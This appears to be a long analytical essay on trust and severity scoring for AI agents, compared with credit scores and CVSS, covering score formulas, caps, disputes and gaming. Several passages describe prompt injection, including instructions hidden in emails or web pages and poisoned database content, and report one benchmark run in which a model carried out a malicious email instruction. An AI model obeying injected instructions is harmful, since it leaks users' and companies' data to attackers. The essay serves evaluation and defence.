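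Raters who combine several marks into one score should publish the marks too. Hood suggests five: provenance (how well the agent's identity has been established), attestation (technical evidence about the software that is running), behavioural history, reputation among other agents, and compliance with policy. In his example, an agent has marks of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85, no mark yet for reputation, and a combined score of 0.78. The plain average of the four marks is 0.825, so the rater must have combined them in some other way, and the reader can't work out how. Hood recommends that raters publish their methods but doesn't require it.

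Hood also counts identity twice, once in a separate "trust tier" and again in the score. The tier reflects the strength of an agent's identity check, and Hood insists that nobody confuse it with the score. For example, an agent in the top tier can have a poor score of 0.30 because it has behaved badly. But the suggested provenance mark depends on the same identity check, so a well-identified agent can gain points in a score meant to rate its behaviour.

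AGTP-TRUST is an individual internet draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and it expires after six months unless someone replaces it. Hood added the comparison with credit bureaus in the June 2026 revision and updated the draft again on 30 October. He describes the list of marks and the guidance on computing them as placeholders.

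The Agent Name Service (ANS) also leaves scoring to competing raters, but it keeps different kinds of evidence separate. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) opens with a company's payment agent instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker could register a similar-looking web address and get a valid certificate for it, so the payment agent needs better proof of who it is dealing with. ANS ties each agent to a domain name and records each registered version in a public log that nobody can edit without detection.

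Raters then build a Trust Index from three layers of evidence. The log provides evidence of identity. Outside auditors assess how well the operator runs its systems, usually every few months or once a year. Transaction records, settlement rates and disputes provide evidence of behaviour, which can change within seconds. A companion specification from GoDaddy, where Courtney works, divides the index into five dimensions: integrity, identity, solvency, behaviour and safety.

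Keeping these dimensions apart matters because operators can improve some of them without changing how the agent acts. In the ANS draft, an operator raises its identity score by obtaining a certificate that names its organization. The certificate is useful to someone about to wire $50,000, but it is no evidence that the agent reads invoices correctly.

A behaviour rating can also change before a certificate is revoked. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes an agent whose success rate collapses after an attack. Its behaviour score drops at once, so other agents can refuse to connect before anyone revokes its certificate. GoDaddy also says the index combines scores from all three layers, so some raters may still offer a single total. ANS is another individual internet draft, and the April 2026 version was due to expire on 15 October.

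### Published formulas

HOL's HCS-25 supplies a formula, which neither internet draft does. It uses 16 kinds of evidence, including uptime, marketplace results, benchmark scores and reviews from ERC-8004, a public registry of feedback on agents. Small programs called adapters convert each kind to a mark from 0 to 100. The overall score is the weighted average of these marks. It is published with its date and the version of the settings used, so anyone with the same inputs can check it.

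HOL gives an example with a total of 87.4:

| Component | Mark | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.7 | 1 |
| Outside feedback | 73.1 | 1 |
| Quality of checked outputs | 92.3 | 1 |
| Coverage of the output checks | 85.0 | 1 |
| Basic arithmetic test | 86.0 | 0.5 |

The marks multiplied by their weights add up to 393.1, and dividing that by the sum of the weights, 4.5, gives 87.36, which rounds to 87.4. HOL lists a single weight of 1 for output checks, but the total comes out right only if both output marks get that weight, so output checks count twice. A published formula has the advantage of letting readers find such details.

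The default weights are harder to defend. The largest by far is 6, for "Arena battles", which measure how often people prefer a model's answer to a rival's. People may well prefer the answers of a model that would be careless as a shopping agent. A model's size in parameters has a weight of 2, while checks on its outputs have a weight of 1. Adding an Arena mark of 95 to the marks in the table would raise the total to 91.7, and that mark would account for 57% of the weight.

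HOL lets each registry choose its own weights, so two registries can both follow HCS-25 and publish different totals for the same agent. HOL's *HCS-25* also lists the standard as in progress, with the catalogues of signals and adapters still being assembled.

AgentAudit, built in an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, bases its scores on tests of agents. An agent attempts a task in a simulated setting, such as a bank or a travel service, and AgentAudit records every step. It then scores ten parts of the work from 0 to 100, including planning, choosing tools, resisting attacks and reporting results faithfully. The overall score is a weighted average, in which preserving the user's instructions and getting correct results from tools count for 15% each and security counts for 8%.

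Nag and colleagues tested five AI models on nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average total, 95.1, followed by GPT-5 with 80.6. The other three ranged from 22.6 to 57.6. Each model tried each task only once, so luck could have affected any individual result. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own, and may have favoured itself, so an outside judge would make the ranking of the top two more convincing.

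AgentAudit requires a full record of what the agent did, including its plans and tool calls, and some commercial agents reveal only part of that record. A developer could therefore use it before releasing an agent, but the headphone shop could not use it on an agent visiting its checkout.

### A tool that falls from 100 to 69

Sharma and colleagues propose, in their July 2026 paper, a score for the tools that agents use in mobile networks. A tool starts at 100 and loses points for bad behaviour:

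score = 100 − sum of (weight × penalty), with a minimum of 0

There are five penalties, each from 0 to 100, for drifting from approved settings, touching equipment outside the tool's permitted area, worsening network performance, giving inconsistent advice, and other anomalies. Penalties for anomalies fade with time, so a tool can recover.

The running example is a tool that recommends tilt and power settings for mobile antennas. A faulty update makes its recommendations drift, the network performs worse, and the system then records an anomaly.

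| Event | Penalty × weight | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | – | – | 100 |
| Recommendations drift | 60 × 0.30 | 18 | 82 |
| Network performance falls | 40 × 0.25 | 10 | 72 |
| Anomaly | 15 × 0.20 | 3 | 69 |

The threshold is 70, so the last and smallest penalty moves the tool from "Trusted" to "Monitored". It keeps working, but the vendor watches it more closely. If it doesn't recover within 24 hours and its score falls far enough (to 45 in the example), it becomes "Restricted" and can only read data. Other vendors whose agents use the tool receive notice of the changes.

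The score depends heavily on whether the system treats the first two events as one. To avoid punishing a single mistake twice, Sharma and colleagues count only the larger penalty if drift and poor performance follow from the same action within 60 seconds. In that case the tool would lose 18 points and then 3, leaving it at 79, and nobody would start watching it. The same faulty update could produce either score, depending on how quickly the damage showed up.

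The proposal uses a simple weighted sum so that operators and rival vendors can see how much each event lowers the score. This is a sensible reason, and the example is easier to follow than one based on a private formula. The proposal is still at the research stage and has been tested in simulation, and mobile-network standards do not yet include it. The paper describes its names, weights and thresholds as illustrative.

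### A severity score for flaws in agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, adapts CVSS to agents in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current version, 0.8, to 19 March 2026. That version came with a mapping to AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents.

AIVSS rates a single flaw in an agent, not the agent as a whole. As in CVSS, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and a higher score is worse. The rater starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score, then adds 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten features of the agent that could make an attack more damaging. These include acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, long-term memory and the ability to change its own code.

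Added points = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + added points) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or missing safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false information in a database that a public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks company data. The flaw has a medium CVSS score of 5.8, and the agent's features add up to 7.5. AIVSS adds 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06 points, for a score of 8.9, near the top of the high band. Most of the added points come from how the company has deployed the agent, so restricting the agent may help more than fixing the database.

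The formula also produces some odd results. Even a flaw with the maximum score of 10 falls to 6.7 if the safeguards are strong, so no well-protected flaw can rate higher than medium. Scores also bunch together at the top of the scale, which makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Of OWASP's first eight worked examples, three are critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS.

OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores across flaws, because the scores show which flaws are worse but not by how much. It also tells them to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent. But the AIVSS formula adds up ten ratings that have the same limitation. Critics at Carnegie Mellon objected to similar arithmetic in older versions of CVSS, and CVSS 4.0 dropped the equation those versions used. AIVSS applies a new equation to the CVSS 4.0 score.

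### One number, several numbers or a format

The proposals differ most in what they hand to the relying party.

| Proposal | What it yields | Rater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCS-25 | One number, 0 to 100, with its components | Any registry using the method | Draft in progress |
| AgentAudit | One number, 0 to 100, with ten components | Anyone with a full record of the agent's work | Research project with public code |
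| Telecom proposal | One number, 0 to 100, and a state such as "Monitored" | The management system of the tool's vendor | Research paper |
| AIVSS | One number per flaw, 0 to 10 | Whoever assesses the flaw | Version 0.8 |
| ANS Trust Index | Several numbers, from competing raters | Any provider | Individual internet draft |
| AGTP-TRUST | A format for a score from 0 to 1, with optional components | Any rater that the relying party accepts | Individual internet draft |
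| Experian Agent Trust | A token and a trust score on an undisclosed scale | Experian | Commercial service, announced April 2026 |

Most of the proposals that produce a single number also show what went into it, but agent software may use only the total, as most CVSS users do. In AGTP-TRUST, automatic decisions use the total unless a relying party chooses to apply its own weights to the components.

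The weights mostly come from judgement. Nag and colleagues say they have not yet calibrated theirs against evidence, and OWASP calls the lowest value of its mitigation factor provisional. Neither has yet offered anything like FICO's magnifying-glass test.

### How a good mark hides a bad one

Compensation is what happens when a good mark on one component makes up for a bad mark on another, so that the total hides the bad one. Take two invented agents, each with five marks that count equally:

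| Component | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 80 | 98 |
| Using tools | 80 | 98 |
| Memory | 80 | 97 |
| Reporting results faithfully | 80 | 97 |
| Security | 80 | 10 |
| **Average** | **80** | **80** |
| **Total with AgentAudit's cap** | **80** | **30** |

The averages are equal, but a shop would be foolish to treat the agents alike. Agent A is fairly good at everything, while Agent B is excellent unless someone hides an instruction in a web page, in which case it may send a customer's address to a stranger.

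Letting strong components offset weak ones causes less trouble in credit scoring because every component is evidence about whether the borrower will repay, and past repayments show how much each one should count. The components of an agent score often concern different failures. An excellent memory doesn't protect an agent from hijacking, and may make the damage worse if the agent is hijacked.

AgentAudit uses a cap to limit how much high scores can make up for a low one. If an agent scores 29.9 or lower on security, faithful reporting or execution integrity (whether it worked in the expected way), its total can't exceed 30. This lowers Agent B's score from 80 to 30, while Agent A keeps its 80. Without the cap, AgentAudit's weights would let high scores offset low ones even more than the equal weights in the table do. An agent with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would score 92.

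Hood similarly recommends that raters let a weak identity check or poor technical evidence dominate the total, however good the other marks are. He leaves the details to them.

A cap means that a small drop in one mark can cause a large drop in the total. An agent with 100 on everything except a security mark of 30 gets a total of 94.4 from AgentAudit, but if the security mark falls to 29.9, the total falls to 30. A language model helps to assign some of these marks, so a tiny difference in its judgement could decide whether an agent looks excellent or dangerous. The cap also covers only three of the ten components. An agent that completely abandons its user's instructions could still score 85 if nothing else went wrong.

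The telecom score has no cap. Sharma and colleagues give 15 points as an example of the penalty for a tool that touches equipment outside its permitted area. A tool that did nothing else wrong would score 85, well above the monitoring threshold. If the system also logged the act as an anomaly, it would apply only the larger penalty, initially 20 points, under the rule against double punishment. The tool would then score 80 and still be "Trusted".

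A trusted tool whose score suddenly falls from 80 to 20 moves down only one step, to "Monitored", and normally keeps its powers for at least another 24 hours. This prevents the network from overreacting to a brief fault, but it is a poor response to a hijacked tool.

Averaging capped scores can also bring compensation back. GPT-5's average of 80.6 in the AgentAudit tests includes two totals capped at 30, one on a task with a malicious instruction hidden in an email and one on a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. Its average on the other seven tasks was 95, so the overall average hides the two low scores.

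The cap can also miss a failure. On the same email task, AgentAudit labelled Claude Sonnet 5's run "Unsafe_Compliance", meaning the model understood a malicious instruction and carried it out, but gave the run a total of 91. Either the label or the score must be badly wrong. A company choosing an agent to read its email would need to find out which, but it would see no reason to check from either model's average.

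## Opacity, error and the right to challenge a score

AgentAudit's developers published both its label and its total, so readers can see that the two contradict each other. If the developers had published only the 91, nobody outside the project would know about the mistake.

A score can be opaque in three ways. The rater may keep the formula secret, so nobody else can work out how the evidence became a number. The rater may hide the input data, so the person scored can't spot mistakes in it. Or the formula and data may both be public, but a second rater gets a different result, usually because some inputs are judgements. Complaints about "black box" scores are mostly about secret formulas, but data errors are a better-documented problem with credit scores, as are results that other raters can't reproduce with vulnerability scores.

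### What FICO publishes and what it keeps secret

FICO tells the public roughly how much each kind of information counts:

| Information in the credit file | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% |
| Amounts owed | 30% |
| Length of credit history | 15% |
| New credit | 10% |
| Mix of types of credit | 10% |

These weights describe borrowers in general, and FICO warns that they differ from person to person. They are far too coarse to calculate a score from. FICO doesn't publish how many points a particular fact is worth or how the facts interact. In FICO's published illustrations, a late payment lowers a high score by more points than a middling one, which nobody could work out from the 35% weight alone.

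FICO says it doesn't disclose its formula because the formula is proprietary. Its scores compete with the credit bureaus' own VantageScore, so it has an obvious reason to keep the formula secret. Secrecy also makes it harder for borrowers to target the inputs that are easiest to change.

FICO's secret formula does less harm than it could because the company applies the same model to everyone and lenders can check the scores against repayment. A mistake in one person's file is harder to catch this way, because a score can predict very well across a million borrowers and still be badly wrong about a few thousand of them.

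### Errors in the file

Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to find out how accurate credit reports are. In the study the FTC delivered in December 2012, 1,001 people chosen to match the general public in demographics and credit scores reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports with a trained helper. When participants found a possible error that mattered, the researchers sent the report to FICO for rescoring and encouraged them to dispute the error. They then compared each person's reports and scores from before and after the dispute.

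| Finding | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their score | about 1 in 4 |
| Got at least one error corrected through a dispute | 1 in 5 |
| Saw their score change as a result | just over 1 in 10 |
| Saw a change of more than 25 points | about 1 in 20 |
| Saw a change of more than 100 points | 1 in 250 |

About 5% of participants had errors that could make them pay more for things like car loans and insurance. If the same rates applied to the roughly 225 million people with credit bureau records in 2007, about 11 million would have had such an error, and about 900,000 would have had a score wrong by more than 100 points.

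Slides on the Utah Legislature's website cite the same study for the finding that 97.8% of credit reports are materially accurate. That sounds much more reassuring than the share of people with errors, but both figures are fair. The remaining 2.2% is about 65 reports belonging to about 50 people, so most of those people probably had the costly error at only one bureau. Whether it hurt them depended on which bureau their lender used.

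The FTC study probably missed many errors that raised people's scores, because people have little reason to dispute them. Participants also had expert help, so someone working alone might get fewer errors corrected.

FICO ran the corrected files through its model, so the researchers could compare the scores and see how much each error had lowered them without needing the formula. But this worked only because FICO agreed to take part.

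### What US law gives the person scored

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the main US law on credit files, requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate and lets people see their own files. Anyone can get free reports from all three bureaus through one official website.

A lender that turns down a loan because of something in a credit report must send the applicant an adverse action notice. According to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the notice must explain that the applicant can get a free copy of the report from the bureau that supplied it and can dispute anything inaccurate. Since 2011, the notice has also had to include any credit score the lender used and the main factors that lowered the score.

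The Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately entitles the applicant to specific reasons for the refusal. Under the rules that implement it, a lender has to name the actual reasons, such as high balances or a short credit history, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. This right is useful when the formula is secret, because the applicant still learns what counted most.

An applicant who finds an error can dispute it. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises contacting both the credit bureau and the company that supplied the information. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, which mostly means asking the supplier to check its records. It must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify.

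If the error stays, the applicant can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that published this advice. The agency forwards the complaint to the credit bureau, which has up to 60 days to give a final response. The applicant can also sue.

All of this protects people against wrong facts. A borrower can dispute a loan that belongs to someone else, but not the number of points FICO's model deducted for a payment that really was late.

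### How well disputes work now

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report, which lowered her score by roughly 85 points. ProPublica (2026) reports that she disputed the debt twice with the three credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, but all three replied that they had verified it. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for the debt. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. After nearly a year of disputes, she sued all three bureaus.

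One case proves little, but ProPublica also analyzed the CFPB's complaint data. Experian reported giving relief, usually a change to the credit report, in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had fallen by about half by October 2025. Equifax showed no similar decline.

ProPublica connects the declines to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB, which froze investigations and dropped enforcement actions. The best evidence for this is Equifax, which agreed days before the administration took office to pay $15 million and accept a binding order to improve how it handles disputes. All three companies faced the same law and similarly large numbers of complaints, but Equifax, the only one under a new order, kept correcting errors at about its previous rate. However, three companies are a very small sample, and the order did not specifically cover complaints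 sent through the CFPB.

The bureaus argue that many complaints come from credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative information whether or not it is accurate. The CFPB, which received more than 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025, now largely agrees. It also notes that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before.

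These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. Complaints of all kinds more than doubled in 2025, from about 3.2 million to 6.6 million, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), so more people could get relief while a smaller share did. The CFPB's stronger objection is its finding that companies had been using different definitions of relief, which makes comparisons between the bureaus unreliable. Different definitions could explain why one bureau's relief rate is always higher than another's, but they could explain the collapse in Experian's rate within a year only if Experian had changed its own definition or practice. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) does show Experian moving towards administrative responses, a category for complaints that a company thinks it has grounds not to answer, such as those from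 unauthorized third parties.

In June, PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reported that the CFPB had told consumers to finish disputing an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency. About 90% of people in the relevant group of complaints said they had already gone to the credit bureau, but the bureaus' records did not always confirm this. Experian's mostly did, but from 2024 to mid-2025 Equifax confirmed a previous dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%.

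Capacity is a problem too. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items. If they had checked every item by hand, each worker would have had about half a minute per item. (TransUnion says it has added staff since but won't give a number.)

The right to dispute an error is therefore much more useful when a regulator is watching. Experian, the bureau now selling trust scores for AI agents, had the lowest relief rate in ProPublica's analysis. The company says it investigates all legitimate complaints.

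### When the formula is public

CVSS has always had a public formula and public vectors, yet its scores are still hard to agree on. This suggests that secrecy is not the main problem, and that publishing the formula, the usual remedy for a secret score, is not enough.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* with 196 people who score flaws using CVSS and had an average of 6.5 years' experience. Each participant scored four flaws from written descriptions, using version 3.1. The researchers chose common types of flaw and focused on three questions that experienced raters had told them cause arguments: where an attack comes from, whether the victim has to do something, and whether the damage can spread (scope).

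One of the flaws was stored cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page so that it runs in the browser of anyone who visits. In the official examples, visiting the page counts as an action by the victim, but only 58% of participants rated it that way. On scope, participants split about 60 to 40 on every flaw where the researchers examined it, and one participant commented, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

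Disagreements like these can change what a company does. The table applies the version 3.1 formula to a typical flaw of this kind. An attacker can exploit it easily over the internet without an account, causing a low loss of confidentiality and integrity and no loss of availability.

| | Damage stays in the component | Damage can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting the page counts as an action | 5.4 | 6.1 |
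| Visiting the page doesn't count | 6.5 | 7.2 |

A company that patches every flaw rated 7 or higher would patch this one under only one of the four readings, even though all four raters would have calculated their scores correctly.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again. Nobody had given them new information, but 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. Some of the disagreement between raters therefore comes from individuals scoring inconsistently rather than from settled differences of opinion.

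Participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, but those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% had never read those documents, and the typical rating took five minutes. Most participants knew that scores vary between raters but still considered CVSS useful.

Wunder and colleagues picked questions known to be difficult, so their results probably overstate how much raters disagree about an average flaw. Version 4.0 has since dropped the scope question and now separates passive actions, such as visiting a page, from active ones. Both changes address problems the study found, but only a new study could show whether raters now agree more often.

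### A 9.8 that became a 3.3

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and a huge number of other products rely on it. One of its options sets how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. In July 2019 a user reported that an absurdly large number, equivalent to hundreds of millions of years, would overflow the calculation, so that curl might try again within seconds. The developers decided that this was an ordinary bug with no security implications and fixed it in the September release.

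Four years later, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, learned that somebody had registered the bug as a vulnerability without telling the project. The NVD had scored it 9.8. Other websites were already copying the score and warning people about a critical flaw in curl, he recounts in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023).

The NVD had given the bug the same vector as the near-worst-case flaw in the earlier worked example. When Stenberg objected, its staff explained that they had started with very little information and had followed their usual policy of assuming the worst. Within days they proposed changing five of the eight answers:

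| Question | Original answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Local |
| Privileges required | None | Low |
| Confidentiality loss | High | None |
| Integrity loss | High | None |
| Availability loss | High | Low |
| **Score** | **9.8** | **3.3** |

Stenberg also asked MITRE to withdraw the CVE. MITRE refused, arguing that retrying too often could overload a server. Stenberg considers this absurd, since a web browser makes many requests at once whenever it opens a page.

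Most of this account comes from Stenberg, who was angry and had his project's reputation to defend, but he published both vectors and quoted the replies he received, so readers can judge it for themselves. Whether the bug deserved a CVE is arguable, but the 9.8 score is much harder to justify, and the NVD withdrew it after its staff reviewed more information.

In December 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scored another curl flaw at 9.1. The project had rated it low, as Stenberg (2024), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*, complained. By then curl issued its own CVE records and could leave out the CVSS score, but CISA regards a record without a score as incomplete and adds one, according to heise's *Vulnerability assessment*. In January 2025 Stenberg rejected the whole system in a post called *CVSS is dead to us* (2025).

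Openness let other people see and contest the NVD's error, though it did not prevent the error and may have helped the wrong score spread. Stenberg could point to the wrong answers, strangers on Reddit could debate them, and the NVD could explain its revision line by line. If the NVD had published only the 9.8, Stenberg would have had to guess how the staff had reached it.

Stenberg's blog post also drew wide attention, which most people can't get, and the NVD cited some of the resulting Reddit discussions as grounds for the change. Sheppard had a legal right to an investigation, which Stenberg lacked, but she received only a postcard. An agent's operator would want both a breakdown that shows where the error is and a rater with a duty to fix it.

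### Agents that score differently on each run

CVSS raters disagree even though the flaw they are rating doesn't change. An agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so its score may change even if the rater is consistent.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five agents each attempted 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, five times under identical conditions. Fixed scoring scripts put each result in a pass, partial or fail band. A task counted as unstable if its five results did not all fall in the same band.

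| Model behind the agent | Unstable tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |

In one medical task, for example, the GPT agent scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 in five runs. A rater who tested it only once could have reported either complete success or complete failure. The scoring scripts gave the same result every time the researchers reran them on the same saved output, so they did not cause the variation.

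The share of unstable tasks also varied between sets of runs. In a separate set on 87 tasks, including these 50, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on only 25% of tasks, compared with 46% in the table. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures and conclude that five runs per task is still a small sample. Newer models are not clearly more stable. Claude Opus 5.5 was unstable on 38% of the same 50 tasks, more than Opus 5, but it was more stable than Opus 5 on a second benchmark.

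These are benchmark scores, and a commercial trust score built on a long record of real orders would have less random error. Suppose an agent handles 90% of orders properly. An estimate of that rate from nine orders would typically be off by about ten percentage points, and one from 1,000 orders by about one point. The error is largest for new agents, just-updated agents, and scores based on a handful of tests, such as AgentAudit's single runs.

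Because an agent's results can vary between runs, its score can be unreliable even if the rater keeps nothing secret. Publishing the number of runs and the spread of results would help readers judge the score's reliability, but publishing the formula wouldn't. If an operator can dispute a bad result by demanding a retest, the rater also needs a rule about how many runs count. Otherwise the operator can keep asking until the agent scores well by chance.

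### Who could dispute an agent's score

The AGTP-TRUST draft lets raters keep their formulas private and also leaves disputes to them, with no procedure of its own. Hood lists dispute handling among the things credit bureaus already know how to do and could extend to agents. This looks optimistic given what has happened to credit disputes since 2024.

No US statute like the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers agents as such, and it isn't obvious who should hold the rights if one did. Suppose a shop wrongly reports the headphone order as fraud and the agent's score falls. The traveller knows the order was genuine, but probably can't see the agent's records and may find it easier to switch agents than to dispute the report. The operator, the company that runs the agent, has the records, and the lower score hurts its business with every customer. But it also has a strong motive to contest accurate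 reports, as credit repair firms do. The developer of the underlying model may supply hundreds of operators, and its reputation could suffer because one of them configured an agent badly.

A sensible arrangement might divide the right to challenge by the subject of the disputed entry. The traveller could challenge anything that ties the order to a named person, the operator the record of what its agent did, and the developer claims about a particular version of the model. Each would need to see the relevant part of the file, and the rater would have to keep those parts separate.

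Existing credit law might already cover some of these files. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to information about a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life that a company collects and supplies for certain decisions about that person. These decisions go beyond loans and can include whether to go ahead with a transaction that the person started. In 2013 and 2014 the FTC brought cases under the Act against Certegy and TeleCheck. Both companies advised shops on whether to accept a customer's cheque, which is close to what the headphone shop wants to know.

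Experian's transaction token carries a fraud risk rating tied to a verified consumer. If merchants use that rating to refuse orders, one could reasonably argue that it is a report about the consumer. The consumer would then be entitled to a notice, a copy of the file and an investigation of any error. Experian could reply that the rating only helps to detect fraud and has nothing to do with the consumer's character or eligibility for anything. The outcome would probably depend on what data goes into the rating and how merchants use it.

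The argument is weaker for a registry score that describes a shopping agent with a million users, because the score gives little information about any one user. The argument fails for an agent that buys supplies for a company, because the Act defines a consumer as an individual.

The 2010 law that set up the CFPB defines "consumer" more broadly, to include an agent or representative acting for an individual, as the CFPB notes in its 2025 report. Congress presumably had lawyers and relatives in mind. Even if the definition does cover software, it would only help an AI agent complain on its user's behalf, and would give the agent's operator no right to correct the agent's own score. The CFPB already counts AI tools that act for individuals among the causes of the surge in complaints.

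## Gaming by the rated, the raters and the users

Gaming a score means changing it without changing what it is supposed to measure. For example, when a credit repair firm gets an accurate late payment deleted, its customer's score rises, but the customer is no more likely to repay the next loan. The people who issue a rating and the people who use it can also gain from pushing it up or down.

Goodhart's law predicts this kind of gaming. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put the law in its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

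That wording is too strong for credit scores. In 2007 the Federal Reserve found that scores still predicted repayment well, even though many Americans had been trying to raise theirs for years. How much a measure decays depends largely on whether it is easier to move the measure than to improve what it measures. Paying every bill on time for years is hard to do without being a reliable borrower.

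### When paying down a card counts as gaming

A borrower who wants a mortgage owes $4,000 on a credit card with a $5,000 limit. Amounts owed, including how close cards are to their limits, count for roughly 30% of a typical FICO score, so paying the balance down to $500 should raise the score.

If the borrower pays the $3,500 out of wages and keeps the balance low, the debt has shrunk and the improvement is real, even if the borrower cared only about the score. If the borrower's brother lends the money, the total debt is unchanged and the score is too high, because the brother doesn't report the loan to credit bureaus.

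Another borrower charges $4,000 every month and always pays the bill in full. Paying a week early, before the card company reports the balance, can raise this borrower's score by a similar amount with no change in income, spending or debt. The new score may well be more accurate, even though paying early looks like gaming, because the old reports made ordinary spending look like lasting debt.

A better test of gaming than motive is whether the chance of default fell by as much as the score implies. A lender can check this only across many applicants. If people whose balances dropped just before they applied default more often than others with the same score, the model scores them too high.

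The same test applies to AI agents. An operator that fixes a weakness only because a rater looks for it has still improved the agent, but one that tunes the agent to the rater's particular test cases may have improved only its results on those cases.

### The rated: renting a stranger's history

An authorized user may use a cardholder's account but doesn't owe the debt. Women in the US complained that they could not get credit because the bureaus recorded joint accounts only in the husband's name. In response, the Federal Reserve's Regulation B has since 1975 required card companies to report an account for a spouse who is an authorized user, and required lenders to consider it.

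Card companies generally report every authorized user without marking which ones are spouses, so a scoring model can't distinguish a spouse from a child or a stranger. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes the business that grew out of this. From 2007, companies charged people with poor credit a fee to join the account of a stranger with good credit, who took a share of the fee. The customer got no card or account number, but the account's whole history, including the years before the customer joined, appeared on the customer's credit report.

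The industry calls this piggybacking. FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts, which would have hurt spouses along with the paying customers. In 2008 it decided to keep counting the accounts but give them less weight.

Avery and his colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, worked out how much a customer could gain. They took 232,467 real credit records from 2003 and added to each an excellent imaginary account, opened in 1987 with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They recalculated everyone's score with their own model, which ranks people from 0 to 100 by percentile.

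| Borrowers | Average gain, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.9 |
| More than ten accounts | 3.5 |
| Two or fewer accounts | 19.4 |
| Oldest account under two years old | 22.4 |

A gain of 19.4 points moves a borrower past nearly a fifth of the population. More than a quarter of the subprime borrowers (those with scores low enough to count as high risk) rose into the next band. Among subprime borrowers with two or fewer accounts, about half moved up at least one band. A rented account helped much less when the borrower had recently fallen behind on payments. Only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more delinquencies in the past two years reached the next band.

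Piggybacking therefore works best when a person's credit record contains little information. These figures are close to the upper limit, because the imaginary account was better than most accounts for sale would be. Avery and colleagues did not try to count how many people paid to be added to an account, which would be hard to tell from credit records.

They then rebuilt their model without any authorized-user accounts, and its accuracy barely fell. One common measure, the largest gap between the shares of good and bad borrowers below any given score, went from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was larger for people with few accounts or short histories, whom piggybacking also helps most, so the small overall drop supports FICO's original plan less than it might seem. A genuine family account is informative about a young borrower, but it looks identical in the data to a rented one, which is misleading.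 FICO's compromise of giving both less weight is reasonable, although the study did not test it.

The compromise has not ended the trade. ProSight, a US financial industry association, describes companies that still sell access openly. It calls the practice a significant challenge for lenders but concedes that the practice is "not technically illegal".

### The raters: pushing severity up or down

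A CVSS rater can change a score substantially without giving an answer anyone could prove dishonest. The flaw in the earlier worked example scored 9.8. If the rater decides an attack would be complex, the score falls to 8.1. If the rater also decides the victim has to click on something, it falls to 7.5. Each answer may be defensible, but together they move the flaw from the critical band to the lower half of the high band.

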